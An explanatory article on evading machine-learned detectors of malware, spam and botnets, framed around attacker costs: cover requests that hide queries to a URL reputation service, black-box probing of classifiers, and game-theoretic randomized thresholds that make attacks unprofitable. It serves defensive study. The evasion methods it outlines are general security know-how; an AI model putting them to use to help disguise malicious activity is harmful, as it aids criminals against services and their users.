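# When disguising malicious activity costs more than it earns: evasion of learned malware and botnet detectors

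## Learned detectors and what it takes to get past them

A learned detector is a program that tells malicious activity from legitimate activity using a statistical rule fitted to labelled examples of both. Antivirus products apply such rules to program files, mail providers to messages, and network operators to traffic. Attackers respond by changing their programs and behaviour until the detector lets them pass, which researchers call evasion. Evasion usually requires extra work, such as sending more requests or rebuilding a program, and an attacker who is caught anyway may lose an account or a hijacked machine that was bringing in money. A disguise can therefore be technically possible but unprofitable.

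### Malware, botnets and the records they leave

Malware is software that acts against the person whose machine it runs on. Ransomware locks files and demands payment to unlock them, a keylogger records what the user types, and a worm copies itself from one machine to the next. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2020) points out that most research on fooling classifiers has dealt with images, where real adversaries are rare. In security, adversaries are common and have definite goals. A ransomware developer, for example, collects nothing if an anti-malware product stops the program from running.

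A botnet is a group of infected machines (bots) that take orders from one operator, the botmaster. The orders have to travel over a network, where defenders can look for them. In one common arrangement, each bot fetches its commands from a command-and-control server. Bots also send data back to the botmaster, such as stolen passwords. *Learning detectors of malicious web requests for intrusion detection in network traffic* (Machlica, Bartos and Sofka, 2017) describes a detection system built on this need to communicate.

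Defenders can block the addresses of known command servers, but botmasters get around this with a domain generation algorithm, which lets every bot compute the same long list of possible domain names from the current date. The botmaster computes the same list and registers only a few of the names. A defender who does not know the algorithm would have to find the new names each time they change, which is one reason to look for patterns in the traffic instead.

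The data available to a detector depends on where it runs. On a computer or in an app store, it can examine the program file. On a company network, it may have flow records, each of which summarises a group of packets, or proxy logs, which list the web requests that employees' machines make. An online service has the history of requests that its users have sent. *SwarmReconGuard* (2026), a paper on groups of automated agents that jointly scout a service, notes that such a history contains only the requests, the replies, and details such as timing, account identity and message size. The service cannot observe which accounts belong to the same attacker or what passes between them, and each request may be valid on its own.

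### From features to an alarm

A classifier is a program that assigns each case to a class, here malicious or benign. It works on numbers, so its designers first choose features, which are measurable properties of the file or traffic. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) studied detectors of malicious PDF documents in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. One detector, SL2013, checks a document for 6,087 common paths through the internal structure of PDF files and records each as a one if present or a zero if absent. Another, PDFRate, uses properties such as file size, author name and the number of times certain keywords occur. Machlica and colleagues used only a single line of a proxy log, from which they computed the distribution of characters in the web address, the number of bytes transferred and a few similar quantities.

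During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier to match the labels on the examples as closely as possible. The classifier then takes the features of a new case and returns a score, often an estimate of the probability that the case is malicious. An operator sets a threshold *τ*, and the system raises an alarm when the score exceeds it. Machlica and colleagues write this condition as *p*(*b*|*x*) > *τ*, where *x* is the case and *b* the malicious behaviour in question. *PhantomCall* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Windows programs.

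The detection rate is the share of malicious cases that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold can only add flagged cases, so an operator who wants to catch more attackers generally has to flag more legitimate users as well.

Even a low false positive rate can make a detector unusable, because legitimate users are so numerous. Suppose a service has a million legitimate users and 1,000 criminals, and its detector catches every criminal but has a false positive rate of 1%. The detector would raise 10,000 false alarms alongside the 1,000 correct ones. Ten out of every eleven alarms would be false, and the staff who investigate them would soon stop trusting the system.

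A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the unit counted, such as log lines or machines. Machlica and colleagues warn that a detector can classify hundreds of thousands of log lines correctly and still report many healthy machines as infected. The malicious lines may all come from a handful of machines, while a few false positives each flag a different user. They therefore measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, at several levels. On several weeks of live traffic from more than 100 companies, precision exceeded 95% for individual flows and 90% for infected machines. These figures date from 2017 and come from traffic in which no attacker was adapting to this particular detector.

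Hand-written rules, known as signatures, can produce few false positives because each rule matches one known pattern in a web address and little else. This strictness also makes them brittle, since a malware update that changes the address defeats the rule. A learned detector generalises better to new variants because its features capture looser statistical regularities. To evade it, an attacker must alter those regularities, which generally takes more than a new address.

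### Evasion and poisoning

In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with training, for instance by planting or modifying examples, so that the detector comes out faulty. In an evasion attack, the detector is already trained and in use, and the attacker changes only the cases he presents to it. Vorobeychik adds in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that only the malicious side of a detection problem has any reason to do this, since the owner of a benign file is content for it to be classified as benign. The costs discussed from here on are those of evasion.

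Tong and colleagues define evasion in terms of the file the attacker holds. The attacker starts with a malicious file *e*, from which the detector extracts the features *φ*(*e*), and looks for a changed file *e*′. The classifier must label *φ*(*e*′) benign, and *e*′ must still do the harm that *e* did.

### Changing the numbers and changing the program

Evasion is laborious because the malware must keep working, and much research has left out this requirement. In a feature-space attack, the attacker directly edits the list of numbers that represents a file, without changing the file itself. Researchers represent the difficulty of the task with a cost function, usually a measure of distance between the old list and the new one. This lets them use standard optimisation methods, and it works tolerably for images, where almost any change to a pixel's colour gives another valid image.

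Programs break more easily. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that replacing an instruction to write to a file with one to read from a file changes what the program does, and that an invalid byte in the wrong place makes it crash. Network packets must also keep a valid structure. Many Android detectors use features that record whether an app contains some element. *REPLICANT* (2026) explains that changing such a feature from zero to one means adding real code or a real permission to the app, while changing it from one to zero may mean removing something the malware needs to function. Tong and colleagues use the term "conserved feature" for a property that the attacker cannot change in isolation without losing the malicious function.

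The distance between two files' feature values is also a poor measure of the effort an attacker needs to turn one into the other. Tong and colleagues observe that an attacker can insert many instructions that do nothing, which moves the file far in feature space without changing what it does. Removing one small tag that marks a script barely moves the file but may disable the attack. Some combinations of feature values correspond to no possible file, because adding an object to a PDF, for example, cannot make the file smaller unless something else changes too. Vorobeychik acknowledges that the usual distance measures fail to capture the constraints attackers face, and says this is widely understood. The "cost" term in much of the theory of evasion therefore rarely represents an attacker's real costs.

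Attacks that modify the real program or the real traffic are called problem-space or realizable attacks. Such an attack is not guaranteed to exist for a given piece of malware. *Phantomware* (2026) states this formally: if a detector flags every variant of a malware sample that preserves its function, no algorithm can find a working variant that evades the detector. Even when such a variant exists, the detector can still deter a profit-seeking attacker if the variant costs more than the attack brings in.

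Recent work on Android malware gives reason to doubt many of the success rates reported for real programs. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed attacks published from 2017 onwards whose designers claimed that the modified apps still worked. Most of the supporting tests showed only that an app could be rebuilt, installed or launched, which is weak evidence because malicious code often runs in the background and gives no visible sign of whether it is running. Several of the attacks often produced apps that failed to build or no longer behaved as they had before, and the published success rates counted such apps as evasions.

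Scano and colleagues showed that working malware can evade Android detectors on a large scale, at least for the detectors they tested. They built an attack and compared each app's logged behaviour before and after modification, counting an evasion only if the app still did what it had done before. The attack achieved high evasion rates after few queries against four detectors that use different kinds of features. It also cut detections by roughly half among the commercial scanners on VirusTotal, a site that runs many antivirus engines on a submitted file. The attack took careful engineering, and the study does not establish how an attacker's expenses would compare with his earnings.

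### What the attacker knows

How much trial and error an attacker needs depends on what he knows about the detector. In the white-box setting, he knows its internal design and parameters, so he can compute the gradient of its score, which shows how a small change in each feature would raise or lower the score. He can then choose changes that move the score towards a benign verdict. Rosenberg and colleagues note that such methods are effective but require this inside knowledge, and that they are hard to apply to features that can't change in small steps. For example, one system call can't be gradually changed into another.

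In the black-box setting, the attacker can only submit cases and observe the response, but this is often enough to evade the detector. EvadeML, the main realizable attack in the study by Tong and colleagues, sees only the detector's scores for the files it submits, and earlier work had shown it to be effective against both SL2013 and PDFRate. A detector that returns only a verdict gives the attacker less information, because the attacker can't tell whether a change that failed to evade detection still brought the file closer to doing so.

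An attacker who has a copy of an antivirus product can test variants privately on his own computer, using little more than computing time. If the detector runs as a remote service, the service can record every test, and a detector can learn to recognize a long run of odd requests.

### A criminal among the customers

A URL reputation service provides information about web addresses. ReversingLabs' *Network Reputation API (TCA-0407)* documents a commercial service to which customers submit one or more URLs, domains or IP addresses. For each, they receive a classification, a category such as phishing or gambling, and an indication of whether the company has found malware associated with the address. (Phishing is the use of fake pages or messages to trick people into giving up passwords or other sensitive information.) Firewalls rely on similar databases. According to Unit 42, the research group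 of the security company Palo Alto Networks, a firewall briefly holds a user's request while it looks up the address, then allows or blocks the page.

The same answers are useful to a criminal. For example, someone who runs phishing pages at ten addresses might open an account to check which ones the service has listed as malicious, since firewalls begin to block an address once it is listed and the page stops earning money. The service already classifies web addresses, but to catch him it also needs a learned detector that classifies customers by their query history.

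*Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security*, a thesis from the Czech Technical University in Prague, studies attacks on such a service, using legitimate data from the security company Trend Micro. The attacker hides his primary goal by generating other activity as cover. The tests use false positive rates of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. In a service with a million honest customers, these rates would mean 10,000, 1,000 and 100 wrongly flagged accounts.

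In the case of the ten phishing pages, the primary activity is the queries about the criminal's own addresses, which he must make to learn what he wants to know. On their own they look strange, because an ordinary company mostly asks about the well-known sites its employees visit. He can mix in queries about news sites, shops and search engines. These are cover activity, harmless-looking requests made only so that the primary activity looks legitimate. The service receives both in one stream, with no labels to distinguish them.

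The attacker faces two costs. The cost per request is what he uses up on each query, primary or cover, in subscription fees, computing time or a share of a limited daily quota. The cost per detection is what he loses if the service catches him, such as the account and the income that depended on it.

Sending harmless queries as cover lowers an attacker's risk of detection but increases what he spends on requests. If he adds 990 harmless queries to his ten, he pays for a hundred times as many requests, and his own addresses make up only one in a hundred of those in his history. That may be worthwhile if queries are almost free and a new account is hard to get. If queries are expensive and accounts are cheap, he may do better to send only the ten and accept that he will probably lose the account. If the detector is good enough that he would expect to lose money either way, he does best not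 to use the service.

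## How request and detection costs decide whether an attack pays

The idea that an attacker weighs the cost of a disguise against what it earns comes from research on spam filters. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models a spammer who can alter an email in many small ways, each at a cost. The spammer gains something if the filter passes the email instead of blocking it, and will disguise the email only if the changes cost no more than that gain. Later researchers added an explicit option not to attack. With that option and a cost for being detected, a short calculation shows whether an attack is worth disguising or better abandoned.

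### The first cost models

In the 2004 model, *W*(*x*, *x*′) is the cost of turning the email *x* into *x*′, summed over the individual changes. The spammer finds the lowest-cost version that the filter would pass and compares its cost with his gain, Δ*U*, which is the value to him of a passed email minus that of a blocked one. If *W* is below Δ*U*, he sends the disguised version, and otherwise he sends the original. The cost need not be money. Dalvi and colleagues point out that a spammer will not alter an email so heavily that it no longer helps sell his product.

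The filter was a naive Bayes classifier, which scores an email by adding up the evidence from its individual words. Each change to the email lowers the score by some amount and has a cost, and the spammer wants to bring the score below the threshold at the lowest total cost. Dalvi and colleagues showed that finding the best set of changes is at least as hard as the knapsack problem, a standard hard problem in computing, but that rounding the scores makes it manageable.

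Dalvi and colleagues tested the model on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. A passed email was worth 20 to the spammer and each added word cost 1, so he could add up to 20 words without a loss. The filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when the spammer did nothing, and all 481 when he added words. When he could only replace words with synonyms, at the same cost per word, it missed 408. For the other 73, no disguise using synonyms was worth its cost. A second filter, which took the spammer's strategy into account, missed 93 messages when he added words and 164 when he used synonyms. These results date from 2004 and concern a simple filter. They also assume that each side knows the other's costs exactly, which Dalvi and colleagues considered unlikely in practice.

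Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker can only submit messages and see the verdicts. He has an ideal message *b*, the one with the best sales pitch, and the cost of using a different message *x* is

*a*(*x*) = Σ *aᵢ* |*xᵢ* − *bᵢ*|

where *xᵢ* and *bᵢ* are the values of feature *i* in the two messages and *aᵢ* is the cost of changing that feature by one unit. Removing the product's name would hurt the sales pitch more than removing most other words, so it would have a larger *aᵢ*. In the simplest version every *aᵢ* is one, and the cost is just the number of words changed. The lowest cost of any message that the filter passes is the minimal evasion cost, which Lowd and Meek call the minimal adversarial cost.

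Lowd and Meek proved that an attacker can get close to the minimum cost of evasion with a manageable number of queries if the filter is linear, meaning that it adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. When the features vary continuously, the attacker needs to change only the one with the largest weight relative to its cost. When features are either present or absent and every change costs the same, the attacker can find a message that costs at most twice the minimum. Their poster for *Adversarial Learning* describes a test on spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, in which the attacker did almost as well with lists of 1,000 words as with a dictionary of 23,000.

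Lowd and Meek assign no value to a message that gets past the detector, so their method finds a low-cost disguise but does not determine whether it is worth using. They do mention that a disguise can reduce the reward. For example, a credit card fraudster who forgoes certain purchases is less likely to set off an alarm, but also steals less. Their cost function does not count the attacker's queries, although the search could become expensive on a service that charges for requests.

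### Attacking openly, abstaining and going elsewhere

An attacker who finds every disguise too expensive can attack undisguised, attack someone else, or not attack at all. These choices have different consequences for him and for the defender, but models of evasion do not always distinguish between them.

In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer sends the original email if no disguise is worth its cost. He loses nothing by this in their experiments, because they set the value of a blocked email to zero. In *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, Li and Vorobeychik (2018) also assume that an attacker who finds no suitable evasion keeps his original behaviour. They treat each malicious example in the training data as a separate attacker, and the example as what he would send if there were no classifier. One version of this attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that gets him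 past the classifier, up to the maximum cost he will accept. Another weighs the cost of the change against how benign the result looks to the classifier.

Abstention is the choice not to attack, which a rational attacker makes when every available attack has a negative expected payoff. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier*, include it as an action of its own. Their attacker earns *R*₊ if an attack succeeds, pays a penalty *R*₋ if it fails, and pays a running cost *O* either way. Attacking pays only if the success rate exceeds

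(*O* + *R*₋) / (*R*₊ + *R*₋)

An attacker who abstains has no running costs. He may already have spent money on preparation, such as studying the target or training a copy of its classifier, but that money is gone whether or not he attacks, so it should not affect his decision. It would matter to someone who has not yet begun preparing.

Samsinger and colleagues argued in 2021 that, in practice, a rational attacker would attack whenever he had even a slight chance of success, because most crimes of this type went unpunished and the rewards were large compared with the running costs. Their argument depends on failure costing the attacker almost nothing. It is weaker when he loses a paid account or a bot that was earning him money, and weaker still when he must send many extra requests to have any chance of success.

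The payoff of not attacking also depends on the attacker's other options. *Unknown Presentation Attack Detection Against Rational Attackers* (Khodabakhsh and Akhtar, 2021) studies attackers who try to fool face recognition, for example with a faked video. The attacker in the paper picks his most profitable attack and carries it out only if it pays more than not attacking. If he has another target available, it makes sense to count what he would earn there as the payoff of not attacking. He may then leave a service alone even though attacking it would make money.

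Neither an undisguised attack that the detector catches nor an attack that never happens adds to a count of successful evasions, but the caught attack may have done harm before the defender stopped it. An attacker who moves elsewhere does no harm to the service he left, but he now threatens another target. It therefore helps to call a case unattackable if no available attack on it has a positive expected payoff under stated costs.

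### A worked example

The following example is invented for illustration and simplifies the case of the URL reputation service in *Adversarial Machine Learning for Detecting Malicious Behavior in Network Security*.

An attacker needs *m* primary requests to do his job. He sends *n* requests in total, so *n* − *m* of them are cover. Each request costs *c*. He earns *R* if the service does not detect him; otherwise, he earns nothing and loses *D*. Suppose the probability of detection is *m*/*n*, the share of his requests that are primary. The service is then certain to catch him if he sends no cover, and has an even chance if he sends one cover request for each primary one. Real detectors will not follow this rule exactly, but it is a simple way to represent the diminishing returns of adding cover.

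His expected payoff is

(1 − *m*/*n*)*R* − (*m*/*n*)*D* − *cn* = *R* − (*R* + *D*)*m*/*n* − *cn*

The sum *R* + *D* appears because an attacker who is detected misses the reward *R* and also incurs the loss *D*. Khodabakhsh and Akhtar use a payoff of the same form. They note that the reward by itself does not affect which attack is best, since it is the same for all of them. The reward helps determine whether the best attack is worth making.

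To find the best number of requests, consider what one more cover request does. It costs *c*, and it reduces the expected loss from detection by about (*R* + *D*)*m*/*n*². The attacker should keep adding cover until the two are equal, which happens at

*n* = √((*R* + *D*)*m*/*c*)

At this point he spends √(*cm*(*R* + *D*)) on requests and expects to lose the same amount through detection. His best payoff is therefore

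*R* − 2√(*cm*(*R* + *D*))

This is positive only if

*m* < *R*² / (4*c*(*R* + *D*))

Let *R* = 100, *D* = 300 and *c* = 0.5. The limit is then 10,000/800, or 12.5 primary requests. A job that needs five primary requests is below this limit, and the table shows how its payoff changes with the amount of cover. The loss from detection includes the forgone reward.

| Requests sent | Chance of detection | Expected loss from detection | Cost of requests | Expected payoff |
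|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 400 | 2.5 | −302.5 |
| 20 | 25% | 100 | 10 | −10 |
| 63 | 8% | 32 | 31.5 | 37 |
| 150 | 3% | 13 | 75 | 12 |
| 200 | 2.5% | 10 | 100 | −10 |

The attacker does best with about 63 requests, of which 58 are cover, for an expected payoff of about 37. This choice also passes the test of Samsinger and colleagues, because with 63 requests he needs to succeed more than 83% of the time and he succeeds 92% of the time. Any number of requests from 23 to 177 gives a positive payoff. But he can lose as much by sending too much cover as by sending too little. At 200 requests he almost always escapes detection, but he spends his whole reward on queries.

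For a job that needs 20 primary requests, the best disguise uses about 126 requests and has an expected payoff of about −26, so the attacker should abstain. This disguise would evade the detector about 84% of the time, but its cost and the remaining risk of detection together outweigh the reward.

The criminal with ten phishing pages falls just inside the limit of 12.5 primary requests. On these figures he would send about 89 queries and expect to earn about 11. If he could earn 20 with the same effort on another service, he would go there instead. That alternative lowers his limit to 8 primary requests, so he would pass up jobs that need between 8 and 12.5, even though they are profitable here.

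The limit depends on the costs and the reward. If the cost per request falls by half, to 0.25, the limit doubles to 25, and the 20-request job becomes worth about 11 to an attacker who sends 179 requests. Raising *D* from 300 to 700 halves the limit to 6.25, because it doubles the sum *R* + *D*. The reward has a stronger effect because it is squared in the formula. If *R* doubles to 200 while the other figures stay the same, the limit rises from 12.5 to 40. Each of these changes can make an unattackable case attackable, or the reverse, without any change to the detector.

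### When larger jobs earn more

In the example so far, the reward is the same however many primary requests the job needs, so large jobs are the unprofitable ones. In many kinds of crime, the reward grows with the number of requests. For example, someone who checks whether his phishing pages are still safe to use earns more if he has more pages to check.

Suppose instead that each primary request earns *r*, so that the reward for the whole job is *rm*, and that the attacker still forfeits all of it on detection. Replacing *R* with *rm* in the earlier formula makes his best payoff

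*rm* − 2√(*cm*(*rm* + *D*))

For this to be positive, *r*²*m*² must exceed 4*cm*(*rm* + *D*), which simplifies to

*mr*(*r* − 4*c*) > 4*cD*

If *r* is greater than 4*c*, the attack pays only when

*m* > 4*cD* / (*r*(*r* − 4*c*))

If *r* is 4*c* or less, the left side of the inequality is never positive, so no job pays at any size.

The limit on job size is now a minimum instead of a maximum. With *c* = 0.5 and *D* = 300 as before, and *r* = 5, an attack pays only if the job needs more than 40 primary requests, so the detector deters only smaller jobs. A job of 20 has a total reward of 100 and loses about 26, as it did in the first version. A job of 100 has a total reward of 500, and the attacker's best choice is to send 400 requests, which gives a 25% chance of detection and an expected payoff of 100.

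The loss *D* does not grow with the job, so a large job spreads it over many primary requests, while a small one may not earn enough to justify the risk. The attacker also gains nothing by splitting the job between accounts if each account carries its own *D*. Five accounts that each handle 20 primary requests would lose about 132 in total, whereas a single account that handles all 100 would earn 100.

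The number of cover requests grows with the size of the job, which leads to the condition on 4*c*. In a very large job *D* hardly matters, so the attacker only needs to choose *k*, the number of requests he sends per primary request, including the primary request itself. He then earns *r* − *r*/*k* − *ck* per primary request, which is highest when *k* = √(*r*/*c*). This maximum is positive only if *r* exceeds 4*c*. At *r* = 4*c* he sends one cover request for each primary one, spends half the reward on requests, and expects to lose the other half to detection. If each request costs 0.5, a primary request must be worth more than 2 for any amount of activity to be profitable.

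A large number of requests therefore does not by itself make malicious activity unattackable. To tell whether an attack that needs many requests will be profitable, a defender must also know how the reward grows with the number of requests. Both versions also assume that detection depends on the share of primary requests. A detector that responded to their absolute number would be more likely to detect large jobs.

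### Whether the attacker keeps what he took

Both versions above assume that detection cancels the reward. This is reasonable for a payment that a bank can stop, but other attackers receive their reward before anyone detects them. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, give the example of malware in an app store. By the time the store removes the app, its owner may have earned money from purchases and advertising, or taken users' data. In their model, the attacker always receives the reward *R*(*v*) of his attack *v*, and incurs a detection cost if the defender classifies him as an attacker. They interpret this cost as the future attacks he can no longer make.

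In the fixed-reward example, keeping the reward changes the payoff to

*R* − *Dm*/*n* − *cn*

Detection now costs *D* instead of *R* + *D*. With *R* = 100, *D* = 300 and *c* = 0.5, the limit rises from 12.5 primary requests to 16.7. The job with five primary requests now needs fewer cover requests, for a total of about 55, and earns about 45 instead of 37. The changes are modest because *D* was already three times the reward.

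Whether the attacker keeps the reward after detection makes a large difference when a new account is cheap. Suppose *D*, the cost of losing an account, falls to 20 and a job takes 50 primary requests. If detection cancels the reward, the attacker would lose about 10 even with the best disguise, so he abstains. If he keeps the reward, his best option is to send the 50 requests without cover. The service is certain to catch him, but he earns 100, spends 25 on requests and loses an account worth 20, for a profit of 55. With the same reward and costs, any job of fewer than 160 primary requests would pay.

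The detector is equally accurate in both cases, and in the second it catches the attacker every time. Crime can therefore be profitable despite a high detection rate if detection comes too late. Against this kind of attack, a defender may achieve more by acting before the attacker collects than by detecting a larger share of attackers after they have been paid. It is also important to distinguish attacking without disguise from not attacking at all, since an attacker with nothing to forfeit may have no reason to hide.

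### A fixed budget and a profit test

Much research on evasion gives the attacker a budget and counts how many cases he can disguise within it. This is simpler than estimating his profits, but the two approaches can give very different results. *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) compares them on data such as account records and financial transactions.

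Their first attacker has a budget *ε*. He accepts any changed case *x*′ that gets past the classifier, provided that the cost of the change, *c*(*x*, *x*′), is no more than *ε*. Their second attacker looks at profit. His gain from a successful case is *g*(*x*), and he attacks only if

*g*(*x*) − *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≥ *τ*

where *τ* is the smallest profit he will accept. At *τ* = 0 he is content to break even. If the changes do not affect the gain, the condition is the same as *c*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *g*(*x*) − *τ*. The profit test then amounts to a separate budget for each case, with more to spend on the valuable ones.

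One of their datasets contains more than 3,400 Twitter accounts, some run by people and some by bots. They assumed an attacker could buy accounts and interactions on darknet markets to change an account's age and its like and retweet counts. With a budget of 1,000 per account, the attack succeeded in about 80% of cases, averaged over three kinds of classifier. The success rate was 87% with no spending limit and 22% when the attacker had to at least break even. On these estimates, about three quarters of the disguises that were technically possible would have lost money.

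The gap was much smaller for a fraud detection dataset of financial transactions. The attack succeeded in about 57% of cases with a budget of 30, 56% when the attacker had to break even, and 68% with unlimited spending. A fixed budget can therefore give nearly the same result as requiring the attacker to break even if it suits the value of the cases, but this isn't guaranteed.

These percentages depend on the prices and gains that Kireev and colleagues assigned, and some of the methods of changing a transaction were hypothetical. Their search for cheap disguises was also imperfect. In at least half of the cases it found one at or very near the lowest cost, but in a few the disguise it found cost over a hundred times the minimum, so some attacks that appeared unprofitable may have had a cheaper version. Their attacker, however, runs no risk of detection, because he can query the classifier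 for free and deploys only cases that he knows will pass. Kireev and colleagues suggest that an attacker who runs a risk could estimate his chance of detection and subtract the expected loss from his gain. This would make fewer cases worth attacking, as *D* does in the worked example.

The choice between the two tests also matters when defenders train a classifier against simulated attackers. In a third dataset, of 300,000 home-loan applicants, the gain from a successful attack varies from case to case. Kireev and colleagues found that training against an attacker with a fixed budget gave little protection from one who sought profit, and with some settings it increased that attacker's profit. Training against the profit-seeking attacker worked better, and it also made the classifier harder for a fixed-budget attacker to evade. A single budget gives every case equal weight, so the classifier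 may lose accuracy protecting low-value cases while the most lucrative ones stay exposed. On the transaction data, however, training against a fixed budget helped against both kinds of attacker.

A budget still belongs in a profit-based model, because an attacker can't choose an attack he is unable to carry out. In Khodabakhsh and Akhtar's model, the budget determines which attacks are available, and the attacker picks the most profitable of them. In the first version of the worked example, an attacker with 1,000 to spend could easily afford the disguise for the 20-request job, which costs about 63, but he would still abstain. The five-request job is profitable, but if the service allowed each account only 20 requests, the attacker could not send enough cover requests and would abstain from that job too.

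A quota can also deter the large jobs that were so profitable in the second version. With *r* = 5, a limit of 150 requests per account makes jobs of every size unprofitable. The attacker's best option is to hide 45 primary requests among 105 others, which would lose him 7.5 on average. The quota works because it stops him from making enough primary requests to cover the loss *D*. It would be a poor solution for a service whose honest customers often need more than 150 requests.

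These calculations all depend on the attacker's costs and gains, which he knows better than the defender does. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender does not need exact costs. If a classifier withstands an attacker with the lowest plausible costs, it also withstands one who has to pay more. For the gains, the defender should assume the highest plausible value. In the worked example, a defender who believed that requests cost 0.5 would consider the 20-request job safe, but would be wrong if the attacker could send them for 0.25.

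## How the defender's choice of threshold makes attackers abstain

The calculations so far assumed a fixed detector, but the defender can choose how strict it is with the attacker's payoffs in mind. A stricter detector deters more attacks but also flags more legitimate users. The defender can use game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, to find how to make attacks unprofitable with the fewest false alarms. The solution usually involves varying the threshold at random.

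### Why a known threshold is easy to exploit

Defenders commonly choose the threshold that minimizes the total expected cost of missed attacks and false alarms. Lisý, Kessl and Pevný (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, argue that this works only if attackers do not react. In their running example, an attacker tries to break into a server by guessing passwords. An intrusion detection system counts login attempts, and the defender blocks the attacker's address if the system detects the attack. The defender can't make the system too sensitive, because people who have forgotten their passwords also make repeated attempts.

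Suppose the system raises an alarm whenever it sees more than ten attempts per second. An attacker who knows this can send exactly ten without risk. Lowering the threshold to five would halve his speed, but he could still attack safely at that rate, and the system would flag more forgetful users. He may not need inside information to find the threshold, since he can sometimes test his attack against his own copy of the detector.

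Now suppose the defender picks the threshold at random, usually ten attempts per second but sometimes three. An attacker who sends ten per second will sometimes be over the limit. By studying a copy of the detector, he can learn the probabilities but not which threshold is in force. He can still safely send three per second, less than a third of the speed. To leave him no safe rate, the defender must sometimes use a threshold low enough to catch even the slowest attack worth making. The defender must also keep the current threshold secret, because an attacker who could test attacks on the live system without risk would soon find it.

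### Committing to a random threshold

Game theorists use two main definitions of a stable outcome. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can improve its payoff by changing its strategy alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender commits to the strategy that gives her the best payoff, given that the attacker will learn it and respond as well as he can. In both cases a strategy can be randomized, for example by using one threshold 80% of the time and another 20%.

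Lisý and colleagues computed both equilibria for detectors from a real intrusion detection system. Their attacker earns more from a stronger attack if he escapes detection, incurs a fixed penalty if he is caught, and can abstain for a payoff of zero. Half of the attackers respond to the detector, and the other half attack the same way regardless. Across 34 kinds of detector, committing to random thresholds reduced the defender's expected cost by 5% to 20% compared with the best single threshold, with an average of 15%. In the Nash equilibrium, where she does not commit in advance, the average reduction was 9%.

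The saving came from weaker attacks. In one game, the defender used a lenient threshold 54% of the time and stricter ones often enough that the attacker cut the strength of his attack by more than half. The size of the penalty also mattered. In a test with two thresholds and a top reward near 10, a penalty of 5 made the attacker give up altogether if the defender used the strict threshold often enough.

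These settings would be hard to use in practice. In the same game, the defender spent 13.5% of the time on a threshold that flags almost 80% of legitimate events. That threshold alone would flag about one in ten legitimate events overall, far more than most services could investigate. One reason is that the experiment offered only 11 thresholds, ten of them spread evenly over all possible false positive rates, so the defender had few options in the range a real operator would consider.

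Engineers already mix two thresholds for a different purpose. If a detector performs poorly at an intermediate threshold, they can alternate between a stricter and a more lenient one to get the average of their results. Lisý and colleagues point out that this reasoning fails against a rational attacker, who will adjust his attack to pass one of the two thresholds. The detection rates measured on old attacks then no longer apply.

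### How often the detector must flag an attack

The model of Dritsoula and colleagues makes it possible to calculate how much detection is enough. As described earlier, the attacker receives a reward *R*(*v*) for an attack *v* even if the detector catches him, in which case he also loses *c*_d. Let *π*(*v*) be the probability that the detector flags behaviour *v*. The attacker's expected payoff is then

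*R*(*v*) − *c*_d *π*(*v*)

Suppose the defender wants to hold this payoff to at most *G*. Rearranging gives

*π*(*v*) ≥ (*R*(*v*) − *G*) / *c*_d

The best flagging probability is the smallest one that satisfies the condition, because flagging more often would add false alarms without being needed to meet the target. If the right-hand side is negative, the attack already earns less than *G* and the defender can leave it unflagged. If it is greater than one, even certain detection will not bring the payoff down to *G*, because the reward is too large relative to the loss.

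An attacker who abstains earns nothing, so setting *G* = 0 makes attacking and abstaining equally profitable. A slightly higher probability of detection would then make him prefer to abstain.

To produce these probabilities, the defender can rank behaviours by what they would earn an attacker, draw a threshold at random, and flag everything that earns at least that much. Dritsoula and colleagues proved that she loses nothing in equilibrium by using only threshold rules. With *n* possible behaviours there are 2ⁿ ways to choose which to flag but only *n* + 1 thresholds, so the best strategy becomes much easier to compute.

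The boundary here follows the attacker's reward, whereas most classifiers, such as logistic regression, draw a boundary whose form is fixed in advance, regardless of what the attacker wants. How common a behaviour is among legitimate users still matters, because it determines how far down the ranking the defender can go.

### The price in false positives

In an invented example, a service has low, medium and high levels of activity, which would earn an attacker 2, 4 and 6 respectively. An attacker who is caught loses 10. Among legitimate users, 90% show the low level, 9% the medium and 1% the high.

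To remove all gain from attacking, the detector must flag the three levels with probabilities 2/10, 4/10 and 6/10. The false positive rate is the average of these probabilities over legitimate users:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.09 × 0.4 + 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.222

The defender would flag 22.2% of her legitimate users. If she removed the gain from the high level alone, she would flag only 0.6%, because so few legitimate users are at that level. The table compares several policies.

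| Low level flagged | Medium level flagged | High level flagged | Legitimate users flagged | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6 |
| 0% | 0% | 20% | 0.2% | 4 |
| 0% | 0% | 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 2.2% | 2 |
| 20% | 40% | 60% | 22.2% | 0 |

If the defender flags only the high level, the attacker moves to the medium level and earns 4 instead of abstaining. She gains nothing by flagging the high level 60% of the time instead of 20%, because at 20% the attacker already does no better at the high level than at the medium level. The higher rate, which causes more false alarms, would help only if she also made the lower levels less attractive.

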